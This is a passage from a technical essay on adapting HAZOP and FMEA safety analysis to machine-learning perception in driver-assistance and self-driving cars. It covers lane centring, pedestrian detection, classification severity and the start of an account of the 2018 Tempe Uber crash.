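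They didn't do the same for heading, which has only three rows, for "other than", "not" and "intermittent". Errors to the left and right therefore share a row, although in Britain a left error takes the car towards the verge and a right error takes it towards oncoming traffic. "Reverse" would also apply, since a system could report that a car pointing slightly left is pointing slightly right, and the steering would then make the error worse.

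The causes column is the weakest. Lane centring has six parameters with 26 deviations between them, and "incorrect interpretation of camera data" is one of the causes listed for every deviation. This entry covers the neural network's errors, but it would apply equally to any network and any mistake. Molloy and McDermid suggest that the safety requirements could include changes to the network's design or training data, but they list no such changes for lane centring.

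They consider the objection that competent designers would have caught such obvious problems anyway, and reply that the problems do reach cars on the road, citing, for example, a Peugeot 508 that steered itself off a motorway onto the verge while its driver sat in the back. Such cases show that the problems are real but not that a table would have prevented them. They were also trying the method on a small delivery robot in a university building, but the paper has no results from it.

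NHTSA's study reviewed 12 owner complaints about lane keeping and lane centring, which offer a little evidence of the deviations drivers notice. The largest group concerned systems that were unavailable or didn't intervene when needed, which corresponds to the guide word "no". But 12 complaints are very few, and a driver notices missing steering more easily than an estimate that is half a degree out.

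### One degree at 60 km/h

Suppose a car points straight along its lane, but the network outputs a heading of one degree to the left. The steering corrects this nonexistent error by turning the car one degree to the right. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the car then moves sideways at 16.7 × sin 1°, or about 0.29 metres per second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it has 0.85 metres on each side and reaches the line after about 2.9 seconds.

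The same calculation for other errors and another speed gives very different times.

| Heading error | Sideways drift at 60 km/h | Time to the line at 60 km/h | Time to the line at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 0.03 m/s | 29 s | 13 s |
| 1 degree | 0.29 m/s | 2.9 s | 1.3 s |
| 3 degrees | 0.87 m/s | 1.0 s | 0.4 s |

All of these count as "other than" in the HAZOP and "wrong value" in an FMEA. Their duration matters as much as their size. If the one-degree error lasts a fifth of a second at 60 km/h, the car moves 6 centimetres sideways and nobody will notice. If it lasts three seconds, the car is over the line. Errors of the same size that alternate between left and right nearly cancel.

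The example assumes that the car steers by heading alone. Real systems also use the position in the lane, which limits the effect of a heading error. Suppose the steering always aims at a point in the middle of the lane 30 metres ahead, and the position estimate is correct. As the car drifts to the right, the steering corrects to the left, and the correction cancels the drift when the car is about 0.52 metres off centre. The car stays there, 0.33 metres from the line, for as long as the heading error lasts. If the steering aimed 60 metres ahead, the drift would stop only at 1.05 metres off centre, and the car would cross the line before then. So the effect of a given wrong value also depends on the software that uses it. The heading and the position may go wrong together, as may the sign reader's speed limit and distance. Molloy and McDermid expect many common-cause failures in systems like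 this but leave them to later work.

"More" and "less" also don't separate large errors from small ones. Molloy and McDermid calculate sideways acceleration in a bend as the speed squared divided by the radius, and cite the UN rules on automatic steering, which limit it to 3 m/s² in normal operation. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, this limit allows about 62 km/h. If the network reports a radius of 150 metres, the car would enter at 76 km/h and need 4.5 m/s², 50 per cent above the limit. If it reports 103 metres, the car exceeds the limit by 3 per cent, but both errors belong in the row for "less".

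The paper defines a hazardous internal state as one in which the world model differs "significantly" from the real world, since every model lags behind events and every sensor has a finite resolution. But the table does not define "significantly". A team can derive a limit from the sideways drift it allows within the lane, which is roughly the speed times the heading error (in radians) times the duration. If the team allows a drift of 0.3 metres at 130 km/h, the heading may be wrong by about half a degree for one second, or by a tenth of a degree for five seconds. A failure mode that states such a limit is clumsier than "wrong value", but two teams could apply it in the same way.

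The AIAG-VDA handbook already requires a measurable function, so a strict functional FMEA would set the missing error limit before the failure analysis began. The team can derive this limit from the lane, the speed and the steering without knowing how the network works. Checking it is harder, because developers would have to measure errors over stretches of driving as well as average them over separate images.

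### Guide words for the scene

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), had already applied guide words to computer vision in general, but they started from the scene instead of the output. They preferred HAZOP to FMEA because it works when little is initially known about a system, and because guide words are a good source of ideas. They modelled vision as a flow of information from light sources through a medium, such as air, to objects, then to the camera and the algorithm. They divided this flow into seven places with 52 parameters in total, such as the transparency of the medium or the texture of an object.

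The analysis used the seven basic guide words and ten more for space and time, such as "spatial periodic" and "faster / slower". Applying these 17 words to 52 parameters gives 884 combinations. At least three authors worked through each place, and the analysis took a year. It produced 947 entries, more than 884, because one combination can have several meanings. For example, "no" combined with an object's texture means that the object looks uniform, so a program that compares the images from two cameras can't find matching points on it.

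An entry like this describes a circumstance in which a vision system may lose information, which would usually be a triggering condition under ISO 21448. CV-HAZOP therefore supplies entries for the column that Molloy and McDermid fill with "incorrect interpretation of camera data", and a team analysing lane geometry could use both. Engineers can at least test for causes such as a newly resurfaced road without texture or a shadow that looks like a line.

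Zendel and colleagues used the list to check test data for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to the task, 552 not applicable and 106 impossible to judge from the data. They looked for the relevant entries in three well-known collections of test images and found 34 in the Middlebury collection of 2006, 57 in its 2014 successor and 76, about a quarter, in KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car. All three collections lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together. For a learned function, this result is more useful than an error rate because it shows which conditions the error rate doesn't cover.

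To check that the entries described real difficulties, the researchers marked the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. The share of wrong pixels in these areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the share in the whole image. Boxes of the same size placed at random gave roughly the same results as the whole image, so the size of the areas didn't explain the difference. The results for KITTI were erratic, partly because ground truth was missing for more than half of the pixels. The laser scanner that measures the true distances fails on reflections and very dark surfaces, where the stereo algorithms also fail.

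The experiment shows that experts with the checklist can pick out difficult areas, but not whether they needed it, because no group worked without it. The six algorithms were also hand-designed, and a neural network may fail on scenes that experts consider easy.

### Too many rows, or only two

The list had grown to about 1,500 potential weaknesses by the time of Murschitz's *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (2018). The HAZOP–UML paper warns of a "combinatorial explosion" when analysts consider too many deviations or go into too much detail, and Molloy and McDermid use the same phrase. Molloy and McDermid's lane-centring table combines six parameters, ten guide words and three types of road, which makes 180 possible entries for one feature with one sensor. They fill in 78, but they also want to analyse each type of sensor separately and add a column for operating modes, such as moving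 off from a standstill. Two sensors and two modes would raise the 180 to 720.

Weather and wear add far more situations. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, sort the ways a car's camera image can deteriorate into five types, such as ageing and rough use. After they remove impossible combinations, the types have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. A team could work through each type separately, but combining all five gives about 80 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical ones to future work.

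Molloy and McDermid suggest two ways to keep the analysis manageable: choose a suitable level of detail, and note when a guide word only repeats an earlier result, as "less" may do after "no". They see overlap between "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "part of", and think that with experience analysts might reduce these words to false positives and false negatives. They would perhaps keep "more" and "less" for errors in counting objects of the same class. The definitions support this, since "no" and "part of" both mean that the system missed something. Molloy and McDermid illustrate both words with the same picture of partly hidden pedestrians at a crossing.

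The lane-centring rows are less clear-cut. For the drivable area, "not" means the system recognises no road, while "part of" means it recognises some of the road and may keep out of a lane it should use. "As well as" means it treats the verge as drivable along with the road, and "other than" means it treats the verge as drivable instead of the road. A team using only the terms "false positive" and "false negative" could still describe these errors, but would be less likely to think of each one. There is no standard way to decide how many guide words are enough. The HAZOP–UML paper notes that adapting guide words to a new field depends on the expertise of the people who do it, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) makes the same point about choosing the parameters.

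Errors in heading, position and curvature cannot be reduced to false positives and false negatives. The car always has a heading and the network reports one for every image, so a heading that is one degree out is neither. It could be counted as one or the other only if somebody first set a limit that turned the number into a yes-or-no question, such as "has the car begun to leave its lane?". Even then, whether a missed "yes" mattered would depend on how far the car had drifted and for how long.

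## Defining pedestrian detection and the causes of its failure

Functional FMEA assumes that someone can judge each output against a specification. A team analysing the function "detect pedestrians" therefore has to decide first what counts as a pedestrian. Two engineers with good instruments would agree on a car's heading relative to its lane, but they might disagree on whether a toddler in a pushchair or a man on a skateboard is a pedestrian.

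*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), a paper from the car-parts maker DENSO, examines SQuaRE, an international standard for measuring the quality of systems and software. One of SQuaRE's measures of correctness is 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. Kuwajima and his colleagues argue that nobody can count either number for a pedestrian detector. A is uncertain because a slight change in the image can change the output drastically. B is uncertain because pedestrians may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, so "detect pedestrians" could be one function or many.

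They compared 366 elements of the standard's measures with four weaknesses of machine learning and found a problem in only 20 of the 1,464 combinations. But the problem of counting functions matters more here than its share of the total suggests, because an FMEA starts from a list of functions. The team can't know whether the list is complete until it decides whether children, wheelchair users and people with umbrellas need their own rows.

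In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu collected the limits that owner's manuals give for pedestrian warnings in cars of model year 2020. One manual lists people shorter than 1 metre as a limitation and another sets the threshold at 0.8 metres, so a child of 90 centimetres is within the limits of only the second car. Other manuals list wheelchairs, skateboards, luggage, oversized clothing and people who aren't upright. Drivers can learn from these lists which pedestrians the system may miss, but an engineer can't tell from them whether a missed wheelchair user is a failure or a gap that the maker has accepted.

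### Requirements with numbers

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives three numerical requirements for the detector from the rule that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is using it. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or close to it. It must not miss anyone in more than one of five images, and it must place each person within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

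Gauerhof and colleagues estimate that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. Comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h per second, so the car would stop in three seconds and, at a constant rate of braking, cover 25 metres. The requirement therefore leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, for everything that has to happen before the brakes act. Engineers can debate whether that is too much, which they couldn't do with a requirement to "detect pedestrians in good time".

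The limit of one miss in five images allows for the car's limited computing power, and the software that receives the detections ignores changes that last for a single image. The limit still needs a defined number of images over which to count misses. Two misses in a row are a failure if the limit applies to any five successive images, but if it applies to a sequence of 50, the detector could miss someone ten times in a row and stay within it. At 30 images per second and 60 km/h, the car would travel 5.6 metres during those ten images.

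Gauerhof and colleagues also treat everyone within one metre of the crossing as if they intend to cross, since a camera can measure distance but not intention. This rule causes some needless stops.

These numbers don't define who counts as a pedestrian. For that, Gauerhof and colleagues require images of pedestrians "of a type that may use crossings on UK roads" and a "sufficient range" of them. They list what should vary, such as age, size, gait and pose, but a team still has to decide what is sufficient. Gauerhof's dissertation, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024), gives the example of a firefighter. If the specification doesn't mention firefighters, the data may not contain any, and the detector may fail to recognise one. Test images collected to the same specification would probably lack firefighters too, so the developers would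 never record the failure.

Kuwajima and colleagues are therefore right about the difficulty of specifying who counts as a pedestrian, but Gauerhof and colleagues show that a team can still specify how far away, how often and how accurately the detector must find one. As a partial remedy, Kuwajima and colleagues propose writing the specification as a description of the test images. In their example, 40 per cent of the images show fine days, 30 per cent fine nights, 20 per cent rainy days and 10 per cent rainy nights. The detector must recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians by day and 85 per cent by night. If pedestrians are spread evenly over the images, it must recognise 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 85 = 88 per cent overall.

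A team can check that figure, but it depends on the mix of driving conditions. For someone who drives only at night, it is 85 per cent. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes the general problem. Ideally, developers would weight each situation by how often it occurs on the road and require the function to succeed in at least a set share of them, but nobody knows those weights. In practice, developers divide the number of failures in a test by the number of test inputs to get a failure rate, λ, and require 1 − λ to exceed the set share. This is sound only if the test resembles real driving.

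### Insufficiencies in the causes column

A trained detector has no specified sub-functions whose failures could be listed as causes, so analysts fill the causes column with insufficiencies. Burton does this for a pedestrian detector in an analysis he describes as similar to FMEA. In his model, a wrong output becomes a safety-related failure only if the software that checks it doesn't compensate. The table below restates his example.

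| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure in development, with metric | Measure while driving, with metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification; people can check only part of the data | Balanced training set; coverage of the operational design domain | None |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated scores make the network overconfident | Temperature scaling; remaining error and accuracy rates | None |
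| False negative | Lack of robustness | Minor changes to the image change the output | Adversarial training; resistance to altered images | Robustness certificates; size of change they cover |
| False negative | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification; people can check only part of the data | Balanced training set; coverage of the operational design domain | Comparison with other sensor data; share of errors caught |
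| False positive | Reliance on misleading cues | Accidental correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set; how well the network separates concepts | Checks on the output; share of errors caught |
| False positive | Poor generalisation | Conditions drift away from the training data | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs; share of errors caught |

Generalisation is the ability to handle images that were not in the training set. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant, so that objects reported with a confidence of 0.8 are present about 80 per cent of the time. In adversarial training, the training set includes images that developers have altered to mislead the network.

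The last two columns are the most useful part for an FMEA team because they pair each measure with a number. They also show that the two errors need different measures. Burton expects simple filters to catch many false positives, since a person who appears in one image and vanishes in the next is probably not there. A false negative leaves a filter nothing to examine, so the car needs another source of data, such as radar. Without one, developers have to prevent the misses in training, and Burton suggests accepting more false positives in return.

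### Causes or correlates

When an engineer blames dirt for a jammed valve, she can see the dirt without looking at the brake pressure, and the pressure returns when she removes the dirt. The causes Burton lists are harder to observe separately from the failure and harder to confirm by removing them.

"Poor generalisation" appears in three of the six rows, once for each kind of error. It means that the network does worse on new images than on its training images. This describes the errors without explaining them, and developers can detect poor generalisation only by counting errors.

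In an FMEA, unreliable confidence belongs under the failure of a related function, "report how certain the detection is". Temperature scaling leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, so a network that mistook a pedestrian for a lamp post still does so afterwards, only with less confidence. Overconfidence explains why the braking software acted on the misclassification.

Sensitivity to small changes is easier to establish as a cause. An engineer can add a little noise to an image in which the detector finds a person, then check whether it still finds them. If it doesn't, the noise caused the miss, because nothing else changed. Strictly speaking, the noise is the triggering condition and the sensitivity is the tendency it exposed. But the engineer can measure the sensitivity separately, by finding out how much noise the detector withstands.

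A gap in the training data is harder to test. The team has to add the missing images, retrain the network and compare the results. Because retraining changes the whole network, the team should also do a separate retraining run that adds the same number of ordinary images instead. Otherwise, it can't tell whether an improvement came from the new kind of image or just from more data.

Burton calls for research into the causal links between insufficiencies, errors and failures, and expects engineers to establish these links through judgement and measured correlations. He gives no measurements for the entries in his table, which are plausible but untested.

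In her dissertation, Gauerhof searched for causes of failure using real data. She ran a pedestrian detector on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, and picked out people it repeatedly missed and "ghosts" it repeatedly reported. Successive images in a video differ little, so a recurring error is more likely to come from something the network has learned than from chance. She then looked for features that the faulty sequences shared and sorted the errors into ten categories. This is a sensible way to find possible causes, but Gauerhof says only that a shared feature "may be" a false correlation that the network has learned. Confirming it would require changing that feature in the images while keeping everything else the same.

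In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) derive a hazard from each of five limitations of neural networks, for cars that drive themselves under some or most conditions. Poor generalisation leads to missed objects and a collision, and lack of efficiency leads to late braking. Lack of plausibility may make the car swerve or brake for obstacles that couldn't exist, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. Lack of robustness lets a crafted image mislead the car. Lack of explainability hides failure modes from the developers.

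They rate each hazard by the method in ISO 26262, which considers how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control the car. The ratings rest, as they acknowledge, on their own judgement rather than accident data or a panel of experts. They also set a safety goal for each hazard. The goal for poor generalisation is reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen scenarios, but it includes no measurable criterion.

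Lack of explainability makes it harder for developers to work out why a network missed a pedestrian, but it doesn't make the network miss more of them, so it doesn't belong on a list of causes. Lack of efficiency is the most conventional of the five, since engineers can time the network and buy a faster processor. Pavlitska and colleagues distinguish limitations that come from "nurture", such as biased data or poor labels, from those that come from the nature of the network. This distinction would help a team choose actions, because developers can often fix the first kind, while the second is much harder to remove.

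### Five rows for one function

A team needs one stated function to fill in the rows of an FMEA. The function below builds on the requirements of Gauerhof and colleagues and, for illustration, adds a time limit, a ban on false reports and a definition of a person.

*In daylight, at up to 60 km/h and from 50 metres before a crossing, report every person on the crossing or within one metre of it. Give each position to within 50 centimetres, in at least four of any five successive images, no later than 100 milliseconds after the image. Report nobody where there is nobody. A person is any human being, of any height, on foot, on wheels or in someone's arms.*

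| Failure mode | Effect on the car | Insufficiency | Triggering condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No function: the detector doesn't report a person | The car drives onto the crossing | Few training images show wheelchair users | A wheelchair user, seen from the side | Add such images, retrain and repeat all tests |
| Intermittent function: the detector reports a person in three of five images | Braking starts late or comes and goes | Small changes to the image change the output | Drizzle on the lens | Train with altered images; test how much change the detector withstands |
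| Unintended function: the detector reports a person who isn't there | The car stops needlessly and the car behind may hit it | An unfamiliar object gets a high confidence value | A life-size advertisement beside the crossing | Check with a stereo camera whether the object is flat |
| Exceeding function: the reported distance is 2 metres too long | The car plans to stop 2 metres too late | The network judges distance poorly when it can't see a person's feet | A low wall in front of the person | Add images with hidden feet; measure distance errors for them separately |
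| Delayed function: the report takes 250 milliseconds | Braking starts 2.5 metres late | The software needs more time when there are more people | Children leaving a school | Set a fixed limit on computing time; use a faster processor |

The handbook's failure modes fit without strain. The table has no severity column because every row would have a 10.

Splitting the causes into insufficiencies and triggering conditions makes the table more useful. Engineers can stage every trigger on a test track, but the insufficiencies are less certain. A team can confirm the last insufficiency by timing the system, but the first is a guess until someone adds the images to the training data and retrains the model.

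Retraining also affects the rest of the table, in line with the principle "Change Anything Change Everything" that Kuwajima and colleagues cite. A team that retrains its detector to improve detection of wheelchair users has to rate the occurrence again for every row whose failure depends on the network, whereas fitting a finer filter to a brake system requires a new rating only for the row the filter addresses.

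Occurrence ratings need more data than a team might expect. If a detector misses none of 300 independent test images of wheelchair users, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If the 300 images came from a few videos of the same people, they would be much weaker evidence.

The table also contains only the triggers that somebody thought of. Gauerhof imitated unforeseen conditions by erasing rectangles from test images, with and without adding noise, then trained a small second network to flag unusual activity inside the detector. Such a monitor could appear in the action column of several rows. It might warn the car about an unfamiliar input, but it wouldn't identify the person in it.

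### Missed pedestrians or needless braking

The same rows can have different priorities in different products. Gauerhof and colleagues mention a requirement not to stop unnecessarily but leave it out of their study. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, connect missed pedestrians with safety and false reports mainly with passenger comfort. Both papers concern self-driving cars, where a pedestrian the system misses may have no other protection.

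An emergency brake that assists a human driver has a different purpose, because the driver is still supposed to be watching the road. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) describes one such system, SMIRK, which brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. Its developers published the software with the full safety argument. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver is in the same position as in a car without it, but if it brakes for a shadow, it creates a new danger.

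Suppose a team is choosing between two networks and compares them over the same driving, which includes 1,000 dangerous encounters with pedestrians. Suppose also that one needless stop in 100 causes a rear-end collision, and that an attentive driver prevents 99 of every 100 collisions that would otherwise follow a missed detection.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 50 | 100 |
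| Needless emergency stops | 200 | 20 |
| Collisions with an attentive driver | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| Collisions without a driver | 50 + 2 = 52 | 100 + 0.2 = 100.2 |

Network B is better as an assistant, and network A is better for a car that drives itself. But the result for the assistant depends on how often the driver overlooks the people the detector misses. Drivers and cameras both struggle in the dark, so the driver is more likely than usual to overlook these people. If the driver fails in one of ten such cases instead of one in 100, network A causes 7 collisions and network B causes 10.2. The table also counts all collisions equally, whether they dent a bumper or kill a pedestrian.

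A supplier that sells the same detector for both purposes can reuse the failure modes but not the effects or the priorities. Borg and colleagues found that these priorities can be hidden in the formula developers use to score trained networks automatically and pick the best one. The formula sets how many false alarms count as much as one missed pedestrian. Borg and colleagues advise the whole team to agree on that tradeoff.

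They also report that simulator images are particularly weak as negative examples (scenes without pedestrians). Real streets contain more things that resemble people than a simulator's designers are likely to include. For a driver assistance system, simulator images therefore give weaker evidence about needless braking, the hazard that the system itself adds.

### Eleven cars and one dummy

Hsu reports track tests of eleven production cars from ten manufacturers. The US road safety regulator supervised the tests in 2020. Testers drove each car at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy with swinging arms. The dummy crossed from the near side at walking pace, ran across from the far side, stood in the road facing away, or walked away from the car. The testers repeated these tests by day, at night with low beams and at night with high beams, on a track without street lights, and recorded whether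 the car warned its driver.

On average, the cars gave a warning in 92 per cent of runs by day, 67 per cent at night with low beams and 83 per cent with high beams. The results varied widely between cars. The table gives the number of warnings out of the number of runs for six of them.

| Car | Day, crossing | Day, not crossing | Low beam, crossing | Low beam, not crossing | High beam, crossing | High beam, not crossing |
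|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| 6 | 8 of 9 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 8 |
| 7 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 5 | 11 of 11 | 3 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| 8 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
| 9 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

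Car 9 always warned of the dummy. Car 4 never warned of a crossing dummy, whatever the light, while car 5 always did but often failed to warn of one standing or walking ahead. Car 7 warned of non-crossing dummies less reliably by day than at night. Hsu used a statistical test of whether each car warned equally often of crossing and non-crossing dummies. With low beams, only car 5 failed. Cars 6 and 8 passed because they gave no warnings at all, so the test is a poor measure of safety.

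Some warnings came too late to be of much use. When the dummy crossed from the near side, car 11 warned on average 1.65 seconds before the collision by day and 0.18 seconds before it with low beams. At 40 km/h, those times correspond to distances of 18 metres and 2 metres. The low-beam warning would count as a success in a table that shows only whether a warning was given, but as a delayed function in an FMEA with a time limit.

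Hsu attributes the inconsistency to the uncertainty of deep neural networks. The tests don't establish this, because they measured warnings from complete cars, and a warning also depends on the software that decides whether a person is in danger. Car 4 could evidently detect the dummy, since it gave a warning when the dummy stood or walked ahead of it. Its failure to warn of crossing dummies could come from mispredicting where they were going.

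The tests are better evidence about triggering conditions. The dummy, the speed and the track stayed the same while the light changed, so the light probably caused the change in the warnings, although some cars had only four or five runs in a condition. The tests do not identify which insufficiency the light exposed. Hsu also reviewed eight public collections of pedestrian images and found three with night scenes, none of which recorded whether the car's headlights were on low or high beam. This is consistent with gaps in the training data causing the misses, but low beams also light up less of the road, and the manufacturers may have trained on other images. To choose between these explanations, an engineer would need the camera images from the failed runs and the network's output for each image.

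## Classifying road users and the 2018 Tempe crash

A detector can find and locate a person correctly but misclassify them. If the only available failure modes are omission, commission and incorrect output, analysts may disagree about how to record this error. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki (2019) avoided the problem in their classification FMEA by giving each confusion of one class with another its own row. For example, "pedestrian reported as cyclist" and "cyclist reported as pedestrian" are separate failure modes. Six classes produce 30 rows, because each can be mistaken for five others.

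### Incurred severity

They rate each row by its incurred severity, which Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, describe as a difference between two worst cases. The analyst works out the worst harm that could follow if the car acts on the reported class, then subtracts the worst harm that could follow if it acts on the correct class. For an object of class A that the classifier reports as B:

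incurred severity = S(A, action for B) − S(A, action for A)

S is the severity of the worst outcome when the car takes the given action. The object is an A in both terms and only the car's action differs, so a correct classification always has an incurred severity of 0.

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h along a city street and approaches something at the edge of its lane. Its classifier has six classes: pedestrian, cyclist, car, lorry, dog and pole. The planner, the software that decides how to drive, has a rule for each. It slows the car to 20 km/h for a pedestrian, who may step out without warning. It slows to 40 km/h for a cyclist and leaves 1.5 metres of space, because it predicts that the cyclist will keep riding along the road. It also slows to 40 km/h for a dog. It stays at 50 km/h for a pole, and for a car or lorry, which it predicts will keep to its lane.

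The table fills in eight of the 30 rows. The severities are illustrative and use the ISO 26262 scale, where 0 means no injuries, 1 light or moderate injuries, 2 severe injuries and 3 life-threatening or fatal ones.

| True class | Reported class | Worst outcome with the reported class | Worst outcome with the correct class | Incurred severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Cyclist | She steps out and the car hits her at 40 km/h: 3 | The car hits her at 20 km/h: 1 | 2 |
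| Cyclist | Pedestrian | The car slows to 20 km/h and a following car runs into it: 1 | He wobbles and brushes the car: 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | Dog | She steps out and the car hits her at 40 km/h: 3 | The car hits her at 20 km/h: 1 | 2 |
| Dog | Pedestrian | A following car runs into the slowing car: 1 | The car hits the dog, and no person is hurt: 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | Pole | She steps out and the car hits her at 50 km/h: 3 | The car hits her at 20 km/h: 1 | 2 |
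| Pole | Pedestrian | A following car runs into the slowing car: 1 | Nothing happens: 0 | 1 |
| Car | Lorry | It pulls out and the two collide: 2 | It pulls out and the two collide: 2 | 0 |
| Lorry | Car | It pulls out and the two collide: 3 | It pulls out and the two collide: 3 | 0 |

A pedestrian reported as a cyclist scores 2, and a cyclist reported as a pedestrian scores 0. The last two rows have serious outcomes but also score 0, because the planner does the same thing for cars and lorries. Incurred severity measures how much harm the wrong label adds, so rows that would all get a 10 in an ordinary FMEA can get different scores.

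Subtracting the ratings is questionable, though, because the severity levels in ISO 26262 are ranks. The step from light to fatal injuries and the step from no injuries to severe ones both come out as 2, but they aren't the same size. A careful team would keep both worst outcomes in the table next to the difference.

Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) also argue in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* that the direction of a confusion matters. For example, mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child. Earlier researchers had arranged classes in a tree and measured the severity of a confusion by the distance between the two classes, which can't express this difference because it is the same in both directions.

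Classification FMEA also has a ready source of data for the occurrence column, because developers routinely count how often a classifier confuses each pair of classes in a test. Suppose two classifiers each see 1,000 pedestrians and 1,000 cyclists. Classifier A reports 10 pedestrians as cyclists and 50 cyclists as pedestrians, while classifier B reports 50 pedestrians as cyclists and 10 cyclists as pedestrians. Both are right 97 per cent of the time, but by the ratings above, A makes 10 errors that add harm and B makes 50. Mori and colleagues observe that the usual benchmark scores do not reflect such differences in severity.

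### How many classes need their own rows

The number of rows grows quickly with the number of classes. The 23 object classes in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, would give 506 rows for a single traffic situation. But if the planner treats two classes the same way, confusing them adds no harm, and the team can merge them.

Mori and colleagues merged classes of objects if German road traffic regulations give drivers the same duties toward them, such as yielding or merely not hitting them. They then split some classes again where a collision would be more dangerous or the object's movements harder to predict. This left 49 classes, which would still give 2,352 rows.

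They found that most confusions between legal categories would lead the car to break a rule, and they count all of these as critical. One category could safely stand in for another in only two cases. If they are right, a team can't solve the problem by choosing the more cautious class whenever the classifier is in doubt. But breaking a rule doesn't always hurt anyone, so incurred severity could still be used to rank many of the confusions they group together. Their results also rest on argument and on the law of one country, and they say that the categories need further validation.

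### Knowing how the car will act

To rate any row, the analyst must know what the planner does with each class. Hoss and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice. A supplier that makes only the camera and classifier may never see the planner's rules, and the car maker may change them later. If a new version of the planner in the example slowed to 20 km/h for cyclists as well, the incurred severity of a pedestrian reported as a cyclist would drop from 2 to 0, even though the classifier had not changed.

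A later paper by Salay and other co-authors removes the need for these rules. It assumes that the planner follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of which actions are safe in a situation. The analyst computes the safe actions for both the scene reported by the perception software and the true scene. If an action is safe in the reported scene but not in the true one, the perception error could put someone in danger. In the example, passing at 40 km/h might be acceptable for a cyclist but not for a pedestrian. This test is easier to apply to a classifier that will be used in several different cars, but it gives only a yes or no, so the team loses the ranking that incurred severity provides.

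Some evidence suggests that the planner strongly affects which errors matter. Researchers developed a score that measures how much a planner's driving plans differ when it is given the detector's list of objects instead of the true list. According to Hoss and colleagues, ranking the entries in the nuScenes detection challenge by this score rather than the usual one would change the order significantly. The planner had learned to imitate human drivers, and a different planner might produce another order.

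Classification FMEA also assumes that the detector has found the object, because it compares the object's true class with its reported class. It therefore omits missed objects and ghosts (detections with no real object). A team could add a seventh class, "nothing", which would add six rows for each. Hoss and colleagues note that Salay, Angus and Czarnecki left such errors to future work, along with errors in position and speed. If the classifier correctly reports a pedestrian, the incurred severity of the classification is 0 even if the detector places her two metres outside the car's path.

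A road user's class alone doesn't determine the severity of an error. Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues point out that errors about pedestrians far from the car's probable path matter less than errors about people on the road ahead. A severity rating therefore applies to one situation, and a team would also need to know how often that situation occurs on real roads to calculate the risk.

### A pedestrian with a bicycle

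On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo modified by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and a human operator was in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, where the road was four lanes wide. The road was dry, and the street lights were on.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) gives an example definition of a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a rider nor a vehicle occupant. Herzberg was a pedestrian by this definition, but someone labelling images might have hesitated because of the bicycle. The paper lists such differences in interpretation among the sources of perception errors.

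Uber's software sorted objects into four classes, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how it treated each: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and other. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated an object classed as "other" as static, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but could predict the pedestrian's path from observed movement if the classification didn't change. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

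The table shows the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. The distances assume a steady 45 mph (72 km/h) and are slightly too long, because the car slowed a little towards the end.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Reported class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
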